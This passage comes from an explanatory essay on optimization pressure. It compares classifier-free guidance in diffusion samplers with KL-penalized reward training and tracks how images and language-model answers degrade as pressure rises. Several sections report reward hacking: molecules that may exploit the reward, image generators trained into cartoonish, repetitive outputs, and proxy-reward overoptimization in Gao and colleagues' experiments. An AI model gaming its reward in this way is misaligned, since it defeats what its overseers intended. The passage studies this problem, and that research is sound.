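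In their other set of tests, Frans and colleagues labeled an action "yes" if its estimated advantage was at least zero and "no" otherwise, which makes the factor 1 or 0. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the target policy should be the same at every positive *w*. They nevertheless found that changing *w* could improve performance.

The improvement may come from the sampling, but it can't come from the tilt in the formula. A half-denoised action could still turn out good or bad, so its chance of a "yes" is usually between 0 and 1, and *w* does change the path from there. Guidance can help for reasons unrelated to a KL penalty, so a better result at a higher *w* doesn't by itself confirm that the guidance scale and the penalty's strength are the same thing.

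Guidance also works on models that write one token, or fragment of text, at a time. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) trained a small language model to write chemical formulas for molecules with requested properties. To pursue a new reward, they sampled many sets of properties, compared the model's next-token predictions with and without each set, and added up the differences, giving more weight to the sets that scored well. This approximately tilts the model toward tokens that lead to high rewards.

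Across 24 reward functions, the method achieved gains similar to those from many steps of reinforcement learning, while keeping the molecules varied. Raising the guidance strength from 1 to 2 helped somewhat, but raising it to 8 made no further difference. One possible reason is that Peysakhovich and Berman added a safeguard that, at each step, allows only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the unguided model's probability. The remaining tokens are excluded however high the reward.

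For several rewards, reinforcement learning exceeded the best score that Peysakhovich and Berman had expected from their data by producing valid molecules very unlike anything in the training set. The researchers could not say whether this was legitimate optimization or exploitation of the reward. A chemist looking for new drugs might want such molecules, but a designer worried about errors in the reward would want to check them first.

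### Asking for a level instead of the maximum

Frans and colleagues' yes-or-no label discards information about how good an action is. Labeling each action with its numerical advantage, then requesting a high value, keeps that information. But Zhou and Levine (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* that ordinary guidance then no longer matches the KL-penalized solution, because it favors actions whose advantage equals the requested number and penalizes better actions as well as worse ones.

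In the bell curve example, suppose the label y is a noisy measurement of the advantage x, with a variance of 1. The reward in guidance is the logarithm of the label's probability, which is −(y − x)²/2 plus a constant. It is highest at x = y and falls on both sides. If the request is y = 4, the guided distribution has an average of 4*w*/(1 + *w*) and a variance of 1/(1 + *w*). The average is 2 at *w* = 1 and 3.6 at *w* = 9, and it never passes 4. Under a KL penalty with reward x, the average is λ and has no upper limit.

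Zhou and Levine's repair is to guide with the difference between a high request and a low one. With requests of 1 and −1, the combined reward is

−(1 − x)²/2 + (−1 − x)²/2 = 2x.

The squared terms cancel, leaving a reward that keeps rising with x. At *w* = 2 the policy is N(4,1), although neither request was for a value above 1. In general, with measurement variance σ², the effective 1/β is *w* times the gap between the two requests, divided by σ². The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the labels being contrasted as well as the guidance scale.

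Another, more basic problem was that in ordinary policies trained on numeric advantages, the number had little effect on the network's output. Changing the requested advantage altered the chosen action less than half as much as changing the random noise did. Zhou and Levine trained a separate component to add the request's effect to an ordinary imitation policy. They also trained this component on actions sampled from that policy, each labeled with its estimated advantage.

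The complete method beat earlier ones on 26 simulated manipulation tasks. Zhou and Levine also isolated the effect of the guidance by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only how they sampled from it. Contrasting two requests did about as well as ordinary guidance on 20 tasks with varied and often clumsy recordings, and much better on the other 6, where the recordings came from near-expert demonstrations. Such data may contain no examples of a very high request, in which case the network responds badly, while two moderate requests stay within the range it was trained on. But too large a guidance weight still usually hurt performance.

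Stopping at the requested level is a defect in robots, but it could be useful for mild optimization. As *w* grows, ordinary guidance on an accurate numeric label concentrates on actions at the requested level and chooses among them in proportion to their probability under the prior. An agent guided this way would favor familiar ways of meeting its target, whereas the satisficer described earlier might use any extreme plan that meets it. Ordinary actions must be able to reach the requested level, because an impossibly high request makes the agent a maximizer again. The advantage estimate must also be right, because a harmful action that it places at the requested level would satisfy the request as well as a good one.

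## Does a guided sampler produce the distribution that the formula names?

A guided sampler generally does not produce the tilted distribution, even with perfect networks and infinitely small steps. To do so, at each step it would have to follow the slope of a suitably noised version of that distribution. An ordinary diffusion model can't supply that slope because it has learned noisy versions of the prompted and unprompted distributions separately, and guidance combines those. The method therefore adds noise before tilting, when it should do the reverse. The two orders give the same result only at the end of sampling, when no noise is left.

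Suppose the unprompted and prompted distributions are bell curves centered on zero, with variances of 2 and 1. At *w* = 3 the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.5, so adding noise with a variance of 1 gives 1.5. The sampler instead combines the two distributions after noise has been added to each. Their variances are then 3 and 2, and combining them at *w* = 3 gives 1.2. The sampler's target at that stage is therefore too narrow, and such errors add up over the run.

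Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved this example exactly for two common samplers. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step, while DDIM adds none. Without guidance they produce the same distribution, but with guidance the variances of their samples come apart:

| Guidance scale | Tilted formula, 2/(*w* + 1) | DDPM, (2 − 2^(2−2*w*))/(2*w* − 1) | DDIM, 2^(1−*w*) |
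|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *w* = 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| *w* = 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.063 |
| *w* = 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.0020 |

At *w* = 10, DDIM's samples are as narrow as the tilted formula would make them at *w* = 1,023. Converting this guidance scale into a KL penalty with β = 1/*w* would therefore underestimate the optimization pressure by a factor of about 100.

Correcting the scale wouldn't fix this in general, because the shape of the sampled distribution can be wrong too. In Bradley and Nakkiran's other example, each of two labels has its own well-separated cluster, so the tilted distribution is almost the same as the ordinary prompted one for any *w* ≥ 1. But both samplers moved the cluster away from its correct center, and DDIM also made it lopsided.

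Bradley and Nakkiran also worked out what guided DDPM does instead. In the limit of small steps, it alternates between an ordinary denoising step toward the prompted distribution and a small random step toward a noisy distribution tilted at a scale of 2*w* − 1. A single random step isn't enough to reach that tilted distribution before the noise level changes. When they added more of these random steps on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, the effective guidance seemed to get stronger and image quality tended to improve.

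The huge gap between DDPM and DDIM may occur only in simple examples. On real images the two seem to behave similarly, and Bradley and Nakkiran leave the reason as an open question.

### Samples at the edge of a class

If every picture is plainly either a corgi or a cat, a perfect classifier gives corgi pictures a "corgi" probability of 1 and cat pictures a probability of 0. The tilted distribution is then the same at every positive *w*, as it was with the yes-or-no labels for robot actions.

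Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that the samples move anyway. For two classes on separate stretches of a line, nearly all the samples end up close to the end of the chosen class that is farthest from the other class as *w* grows. This happens because the classes overlap while the pictures are still noisy. A blurry shape that is very unlike a cat is more clearly a corgi, so guidance pushes the sample toward an extreme corgi long before the picture is finished, even though a finished picture gets no extra reward for being extreme.

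The effect also appears when the classes overlap. For bell curves centered on 1 and −1, samples from the tilted formula move outward roughly as the logarithm of *w*, while guided samples move outward roughly as the square root of *w*. At *w* = 101, the formula's distribution peaks at about 2.5, but a typical guided sample lands near 10.

Errors in real networks make this worse. A strongly guided sample swings past the edge of the class before coming back to the outer end. There is little training data past the edge, so the network may be inaccurate there, and an error can stop the sample from returning. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that no matter how small the network's average error is, there are cases where a large enough *w* sends nearly every sample outside the range of the data. They suggest using the largest *w* at which samples don't swing past the edge and back.

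In *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that guidance makes samples more recognizable as members of their class for mixtures of bell curves whose centers meet certain conditions. With DDIM, it also makes them less varied. Both results match everyday experience with image generators. The conditions matter because, when three classes lie in a row, recognizability changes abruptly as guidance gets stronger. We would also expect clearer and less varied pictures from the tilted formula, so seeing them at high guidance doesn't confirm that the sampler follows it.

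The mismatch extends beyond prompts and continuous data such as pixels. *REPA-G* (2026) points out that guidance by a more general score, such as similarity to another image's features, misses its tilted distribution. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found the same in small examples with discrete data.

### Magnified features and a bounded collapse

In the corgi example, the unprompted distribution is a mixture of all the classes. Real image generators don't quite match this, because they make much worse images without a prompt than with one. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, by Pfrommer and colleagues, therefore treats the unprompted distribution as a single bell curve and the prompted distribution as a mixture of several, which might stand for foxes facing left and foxes facing right.

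In this model, guidance pushes each sample *w* times as hard away from the unprompted average. That push would be exactly right for a mixture whose components are *w* times as far out and have *w* times the variance, if the sampler also started from noise with *w* times the usual variance. But it starts from ordinary noise, which lies closer to zero, so too many samples start near zero and the output crowds toward the picture that the sampler would produce if it started exactly at zero.

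Pfrommer and colleagues give an example with exact answers. The prompted distribution has two equal humps, at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and the unprompted distribution is N(0,1). The tilted formula puts the humps near −3*w* and 3*w* and leaves their variance at 1. The table gives the median distance from zero, with the range of the middle half of samples in brackets:

| Guidance scale | Tilted formula | Guided sampler |
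|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 3.0 (2.3 to 3.7) | 3.0 (2.3 to 3.7) |
| *w* = 3 | 9.0 (8.3 to 9.7) | 8.1 (7.2 to 9.0) |
| *w* = 10 | 30.0 (29.3 to 30.7) | 27.0 (25.6 to 28.2) |
| *w* = 20 | 60.0 (59.3 to 60.7) | 54.7 (52.9 to 56.3) |

At *w* = 20 the sampler's distribution hardly overlaps the formula's, since the median guided sample is more than five standard deviations short of the formula's peak. The guided samples are also more spread out than the formula's distribution, whereas in Bradley and Nakkiran's bell curves they were less spread out. Whether the sampler's spread is too wide or too narrow therefore depends on the data.

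The crowding has a limit. It effectively multiplies the magnified mixture by another curve, and Pfrommer and colleagues proved that this curve never becomes narrower than one of the original humps, however high *w* goes. In the example, starting from zero noise leads to the midpoint between the humps, so both humps lean inward but neither disappears.

They then looked for these effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the newer FLUX.2 Klein, and generators they had trained on ImageNet. They made 10,000 images for each prompt or label at each guidance scale, reusing the same starting noise across scales. They sorted the images into clusters and followed each cluster as *w* rose to 12. The clusters moved outward in the predicted direction, with no net movement in random directions, and their distributions leaned inward as in the example.

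Another test used prompts with two likely outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right. Starting from zero noise often gave badly distorted pictures, so Pfrommer and colleagues removed only the coarse structure of the noise and used the resulting outcome as their prediction. They then made 512 ordinary images per prompt at each guidance scale *w* and had a vision-language model label them. In their main chart, the predicted outcome became more common as *w* rose, but the other outcome still appeared. The chart includes only the five prompts with the largest increases, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it usually is.

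The model gives the prompted and unprompted bell curves the same spread, which Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic, and it assumes a network with no errors. It may also fit less well as unprompted generation improves.

### What this does to the comparison with KL penalties

Garish, repetitive pictures at *w* = 12 don't come from the distribution in the shared formula, so the formula can't support the conclusion that a policy trained with β = 1/12 would fail in a similar way. In the corgi example, the KL-penalized optimum is the same at *w* = 1 and *w* = 100, so the whole change in the samples comes from the sampler.

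Images at high guidance are therefore partly artifacts of the sampling method, so they are weaker evidence about KL-penalized optima than the matching formulas suggest. Even if the images at *w* = 4 look fine, that doesn't establish that the tilted distribution at λ = 4 is fine.

Chidambaram and colleagues' result about network errors carries over better, though only as an analogy. In their construction, strong guidance pushes the sampler into regions where its network is unreliable, and the output then goes wrong. Erdil raised the same worry about searching for proteins, and the worry doesn't depend on the tilted formula.

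### Does reward training reach its own optimum?

Reward training has a theoretical advantage over guided sampling. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exact gradient of the KL-penalized objective always leads toward the tilted distribution. A flexible enough policy with perfect training would reach that distribution, whereas even a perfect guided sampler would not.

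*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that if a policy stays within a KL budget and earns nearly the best reward possible within that budget, it must be close to the tilted optimum. This gives a test for success, but the test is hard to apply because it requires knowing the best possible reward.

Engineers often don't follow the exact gradient. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible texts, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four common ways to do this and found that only one gives the right gradient on average. Another gives a gradient that averages to zero, so training proceeds as if there were no penalty. When the researchers trained two language models on math problems, the correct version did better on both math and college science questions. Two of the others led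 to unstable training or collapse.

The remaining version, popularized by the GRPO algorithm, trained stably but has the wrong gradient. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect penalize a KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, which has a different optimum. With the coin from earlier and β = 0.455, the swapped penalty gives 82% heads instead of 90%. A run can therefore train stably while moving toward a distribution its designers didn't choose.

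Direct evidence also shows a shortfall. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often trained models gave the higher probability to the answer that people had preferred in a pair. They compared this with the score of a perfectly trained model, calculated from the tilted formula. Four open models fell short by 19 to 59 percentage points. Zephyr 7B, for example, ranked 42% of pairs correctly, against a typical ideal of 99%.

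Zephyr's training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrected a ranking that the reference policy had wrong. In this respect, the trained models stayed closer to the prior than their training objective specified. The models were small by current standards, and the test covered only the rankings of selected pairs, so the gap may differ in size in newer systems.

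A fuller test would measure the KL divergence between a trained policy π and its tilted target π*. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes how to estimate this in both directions. Standard reward training minimizes KL(π‖π*), which can stay fairly small even when the policy omits a whole group of good answers. KL(π*‖π) is much more sensitive to such omissions, so it is useful to estimate both.

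A model can lose variety even when training succeeds, though. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, a reward advantage of just 0.1 makes one answer about 10^43 times as likely at the optimum as another that started out equally probable. A model that reached this optimum exactly would still give almost the same answer every time. Repetitive output from a language model may therefore be optimal under its objective, while repetitive pictures at high guidance may come from the sampler.

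Reward training on image generators could be a closer comparison than guidance, but it too can miss the tilted distribution. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) explains that this can happen when the finished picture depends on the starting noise. Training changes where each starting point leads, but not how often the sampler begins there, so it can't move probability from poor starting points to good ones. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) introduced the remedy of adding so much fresh noise during training that the finished picture no longer depends on where it started. According to *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), this restores the tilted distribution in theory, but in practice engineers have to cap the noise near the start and take smaller steps. Pictures from generators trained this way, at several values of β, would be better evidence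 about KL-penalized optima than pictures made by raising the guidance scale.

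## What happens to images as the pressure rises?

As the pressure rises, generated images usually get better and then worse. They match the label or prompt more closely at first, but later they lose variety, take on garish colors or stop looking real. The best pressure depends on the prior, the objective and how one measures quality.

### From fooling images to learned priors

Activation maximization shows what happens with little or no restraint. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, described the earlier methods and their own with a single rule. At each step, the search replaces the picture x with

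x + ε₁ ∇ log p0(x) + ε₂ ∇ log p(y | x) + random noise of size ε₃.

Here ε₁ weights the prior and ε₂ weights the classifier's confidence in the label y. The noise helps the search reach different pictures. The ratio ε₂/ε₁ plays the role of λ.

With ε₁ and ε₃ at zero, the search follows the classifier alone. It produces "fooling images", which the classifier labels with high confidence but people can't recognize. Researchers first tried to prevent this with hand-made priors. Some pulled every pixel toward its average value, while others blurred the picture or penalized abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. Searches with these priors added no noise and tended to end at the same few pictures wherever they began.

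A later method searched over the inputs to a generator network trained to make realistic images, instead of over pixels. The pictures looked realistic but varied little. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, nearly every picture was a close-up of a single plant against a green background, while ordinary photographs of cardoons vary much more. The generated pictures resembled the training photographs that most strongly activated the classifier's cardoon output.

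Nguyen and colleagues added a second learned prior, over the generator's inputs, and varied its weight, ε₁, while generating images of a planetarium. With ε₁ at zero, the search stayed on one picture. With a small weight it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large one it wandered among generic pictures that weren't planetariums. Adding more noise often made the pictures worse, so the researchers used only a tiny amount. That makes their method closer to optimization than to sampling, but the images it found still looked good because the generator made mostly realistic pictures.

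A prior that is strong enough for one objective can be too weak for another. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network so that they could request images in words. Many of the results were reasonable, but fooling images also reappeared, scoring highly for captions that didn't match anything a person could see in them. They suspected that the captioning network was easy to fool.

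These experiments also bear on Gao's prediction that a generator would struggle with faces if its training pictures had none. With a classifier for scenes, the generator made convincing alleys and hotel rooms, though neither was a category in its training set. But it did badly on "people" and "giraffe", which weren't categories either.

### Two measures that disagree

Researchers usually follow the effect of guidance with two scores. Both rely on Inception, a network that classifies photographs.

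Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a large group of generated pictures with a group of real ones. It summarizes each group by the average and spread of the features that Inception extracts. If there were only one feature, the formula would be

FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

A lower FID is better. If the real pictures have a standard deviation of 1 and the generated ones have the right average but a standard deviation of 0.5, the FID is 0.25, even if every generated picture looks real. FID therefore reflects both realism and diversity.

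The Inception score measures recognizability. It is high when the network confidently assigns each picture to one class and the pictures together cover all the classes. It doesn't measure variety within a class, so a generator that made only one perfect picture of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could reach the maximum score of 1,000.

Ho and Salimans measured both scores as they raised the guidance scale. The table gives their results for images of 128 by 128 pixels. λ is *w* − 1, so λ = 0 means no guidance.

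| λ | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

Both scores improve until λ reaches 0.3. After that, the pictures keep getting more recognizable, but FID worsens, and by λ = 1 it is worse than with no guidance.

Dhariwal and Nichol found the same pattern using a separate classifier and 256-by-256-pixel images. Their prior was a model trained on labeled images. A classifier scale of 1 cut its FID from 10.94 to 4.59, but a scale of 10 raised it back to 9.11. The Inception score rose throughout, from 101 to 187 to 284.

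Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and it rose from 0.69 to 0.82 to 0.88. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones, and it fell from 0.63 to 0.52 to 0.32. At a scale of 10, most generated pictures passed as real, but together they covered only about a third of the real ones.

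An Inception score of 284 is well above the score of about 210 that Nguyen and colleagues measured for real ImageNet pictures of the same size. The two teams may have calculated the score slightly differently, but the gap is large. Generated corgis can't be better examples of corgis than real ones, so past some point a rising score must reflect exaggeration. This is a mild form of what Soares expected from the "most facelike" image, though the prior still kept the pictures recognizable.

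Fooling classifiers can't be the whole explanation for the effects of guidance. Ho and Salimans developed classifier-free guidance partly to test that explanation, because Dhariwal and Nichol's sampler follows one classifier and the scores come from another. Ho and Salimans's sampler doesn't follow any classifier's gradient, yet it shows a similar tradeoff.

### Where is the best pressure?

The λ with the best FID was 0.3 in the table above, 0.1 for Ho and Salimans's smaller images, and about 0.3 for a newer kind of generator in *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024). These values are close, but they come from similar priors trained on the same collection of photographs.

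Changing the prior makes a large difference. In theory, a model trained without labels and guided at a scale of 1 gives the same distribution as an unguided model trained with labels. In Dhariwal and Nichol's results, the first had an FID of 33.03 and the second had an FID of 10.94. Among the scales they reported, the model trained without labels did best at 10, while the model trained with labels did better at 1 than at 10.

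The effect of pressure also depends on the objective. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares an ordinary classifier with one trained to resist the tiny changes to a picture that can fool a network. FID was best at a guidance scale of 0.5 with the ordinary classifier and 1.0 with the robust one. At a scale of 1.0, the robust classifier also gave higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53).

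This supports Cannell's advice to improve the discriminator, since the robust classifier could withstand twice the pressure. But it didn't remove the tradeoff, as recall still fell from 0.65 without guidance to 0.39 at a scale of 4.

The choice of measure can change the answer even more. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (Pokle, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) gives λ = 7.5 as a standard setting for making pictures from written prompts, 25 times the best value in the table. Compared with no guidance, this setting worsened FID from 24.3 to 31.1 on the larger of the two models tested. But it raised the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, from 0.279 to 0.306. It also raised two scores designed to predict which pictures people prefer.

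The images therefore support the argument's second premise, that moderate pressure gives good results and extreme pressure gives bad ones. But they don't show which values of λ are moderate in other settings.

### Do the repairs change the tradeoff?

Ho and Salimans had already noticed unusually saturated colors at λ = 3. At each step, guidance adds a correction to the network's current guess at the finished picture. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2025), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, traced much of the saturation to the part of this correction that is a multiple of the guess. Adding a fifth of the guess, for example, multiplies every value by 1.2, much like turning up the contrast. In their tests this part mainly added saturation, while the rest of the correction improved the picture.

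Adaptive projected guidance shrinks the part of the correction that acts like a contrast control and limits the size of the whole correction. It also subtracts some of the earlier corrections, so that the sampler doesn't keep pushing in the same direction. On a small ImageNet generator at *w* = 4, it improved FID from 10.42 to 6.49 and recall from 0.48 to 0.62, with precision unchanged at 0.85. On Stable Diffusion XL at *w* = 15, average color saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but recall only rose from 0.49 to 0.50.

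Another repair is to vary the guidance during sampling. Limited interval guidance leaves it off at the beginning and end. Pokle and colleagues tried this on their larger model, with λ = 15 for the middle 80% of sampling. FID was 24.95, almost as good as without guidance, and the pictures kept 92% of the gain in CLIP score from constant guidance. Pokle and colleagues had tuned the interval for this set of images, so the same setting may do less well elsewhere.

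Pokle and colleagues train a small network to choose the guidance strength from the prompt, the stage of sampling and the half-finished picture. They train it to make guided pictures resemble real ones at the same noise level, with an added reward for a high CLIP score. Compared with constant guidance, the CLIP score rose slightly, from 0.3063 to 0.3068, and FID worsened from 31.1 to 31.7. The learned schedule mostly gave up a little more realism and diversity for a better match to the prompt.

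Adaptive projected guidance and limited intervals do better than that, recovering realism or variety with little loss in the objective. They don't change the prior or the classifier, so the tilted distribution at a given λ stays the same. They change only how the sampler moves, so some of the damage at high guidance must come from the sampler, as the exact examples of guided bell curves also suggested.

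These repairs don't show that extreme pressure is harmless. Limiting the correction also weakens the push toward the objective, so *w* = 15 with the repair is milder than *w* = 15 without it. The repairs also can't fix a bad objective. If a classifier mistakes huskies for wolves, a better sampler guided toward "wolf" will make more varied and natural-looking pictures of huskies.

With more general objectives, guidance can also damage a picture by changing features that never vary in real pictures. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, by Guo, Yuan and colleagues, studies data that vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, and the second is 0 in every real picture. An objective that rewards increasing both numbers will push the second away from 0. Guo and colleagues instead apply the objective to the network's prediction of the finished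 picture. The second number in that prediction is always 0, so the guidance doesn't push the picture's second number away from 0.

They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the resulting samples approach a compromise between the objective and the original data. If the network also keeps retraining on its own guided samples, the average sample's score on the objective approaches the highest the structure allows. In the example, the second number stays at 0 while the first moves to wherever the objective is highest. Like Cannell's retrained planners, the network loses its pull toward typical outputs, though it still makes pictures of the right general form.

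### Training the generator on a reward

Engineers can also train an image generator to raise a reward, as they do with language models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion to score higher on reward models fitted to human preferences. When nothing restrained the training, pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn lost nearly all their variety in pose and background.

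They argue that such "reward hacking" is inevitable. They prove that maximizing reward alone leaves only the highest-scoring image, as Korbak and colleagues argued for text. Randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training doesn't prevent this, because the reward averaged over all the random choices is another reward with its own highest-scoring image.

The proof covers only the loss of variety in training without a penalty. It doesn't explain why the winning pictures look oversaturated or cartoonish.

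Errors in the reward are a more likely cause of that. The models trained without restraint consistently had lower CLIP scores than the originals, so they matched their prompts less well even as their reward rose. Prompts that asked for photographs often produced something closer to a cartoon. According to Jena and colleagues, most reward models of this kind predict human choices correctly at most 65–70% of the time.

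The study compared three ways of holding the generator near its original behavior. One was a KL penalty, with its weight β ranging from 0.1 to 50. Under the same rewards and training method, Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked best at β = 0.1 and broke down at 10, whereas the larger Stable Diffusion XL made high-quality images at 10.

The breakdown at high β is surprising, because the exact optimum moves back toward the original model as β grows. The training method probably causes it, since it penalizes an upper bound on the KL divergence and follows gradients through only the end of the sampling process. An engineer who raised β to be safe could have made the model worse.

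A second restraint, adapter scaling, needs no retraining. Reward training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which users then multiply by a number between 0 and 1. Jena and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, this scaling is equivalent to penalizing the distance between the old and new weights.

The paper's own method, annealed importance guidance, mixes the predictions of the original and trained models. The original model has more influence early in sampling, when the picture's overall composition is still undecided, and the trained model has more influence later, when the details are filled in. This method generally gave the most variety for a given reward, though its lead was smaller with one of the two reward models. KL penalties did better than adapter scaling with that reward model but tended to do worse with the other.

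Jena and colleagues also asked 36 people to compare sets of nine pictures, and collected more than 1,500 votes. Between 77% and 87% of the votes on variety favored annealed importance guidance, depending on the generator and reward. It also did better on quality, but by smaller margins. Most votes on how well the pictures matched the prompt were ties. The study compared the method only with the model trained without restraint, so it doesn't show whether people prefer the method to a KL penalty.

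The method relies on the original model's compositions being close to something the reward favors. That is often true when the reward mainly changes style. It is less likely when the original model has drawn the wrong number of objects, and the method did little to correct such mismatches with the prompt.

### Changing only the starting noise

Another approach leaves the generator unchanged and searches for starting noise that leads to a high-scoring picture. Jena and colleagues describe two such methods, DOODL and ReNO. DOODL repeats the whole sampling process many times for each picture. Jena and colleagues estimate that it would need about 775 GPU hours for roughly 1,600 prompts, while their own method takes less than half an hour. ReNO is faster than DOODL because it uses generators that make a picture in one step.

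An unchanged generator can produce unrealistic pictures if the search gives it noise unlike any it saw in training. Pfrommer and colleagues, for example, got badly distorted pictures from noise whose values were all zero. To reduce this risk, ReNO penalizes noise of unusual length. Ordinary noise with 10,000 values has a length of about 100, so the penalty rules out all-zero noise, which has a length of 0.

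Length is only one property of ordinary noise. If all 10,000 values were 1, the length would be exactly 100, but the result would be a uniform blank. A search constrained only by this penalty could still move far from the prior in every other respect, which is Russell's worry about variables that an objective omits.

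## What happens to language models as the pressure rises?

As the pressure rises, a language model's answers usually get better and then worse, much as generated images do. The score that training optimizes keeps climbing even as the answers get worse, so it doesn't show when the decline starts. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the decline, and since 2025 several developers have dropped it from at least part of their training.

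### A stand-in for human judgment

To find the turning point, researchers need to measure the true reward, which would normally mean paying people to judge a huge number of answers. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

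The researchers optimized for the proxy score in two ways. The first was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score, without changing the model. The second was to train models by reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-*n* picked with a small proxy.

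| *n* | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The method found the right answer with ten samples but not with more. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores are imperfect too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

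### Two curves and their peaks

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. They set the initial model's average score to zero. For best-of-*n*, the curve that fit was

R = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*).

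The numbers *a* and *b* come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Roughly, *a* is how fast the answers improve at first, and *b* is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error. The second can't hold very close to *d* = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

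Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at

*d* = *a*/2*b*, where R = *a*²/4*b*.

For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, so the peak is at

*d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where R = *b*·exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

Optimizing past the peak eventually wipes out the whole gain. On the best-of-*n* curve, this happens at twice the peak's *d*, or four times its KL divergence. On the reinforcement learning curve, it happens at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

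The reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to the proxy's quality. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats. If a better proxy lowers *b* to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats. With best-of-*n*, the same change would move the peak by only a factor of 1.6.

Larger proxies had lower values of *b* in the experiments, while *a* stayed about the same for reinforcement learning. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

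The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

### What best-of-*n* costs in KL

The KL divergence of best-of-*n* has an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let *u* be the share of the prior's answers that score lower than a given answer. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* samples to have rank *u*, the other *n* − 1 must all rank lower, so best-of-*n* multiplies the probability of an answer at rank *u* by *n*·*u*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

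KL = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*).

For the best of *n* samples, the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*. If no two answers tie, this gives

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The divergence is 5.9 nats at *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at *n* = 60,000, so taking sixty times as many samples adds only about 4 nats.

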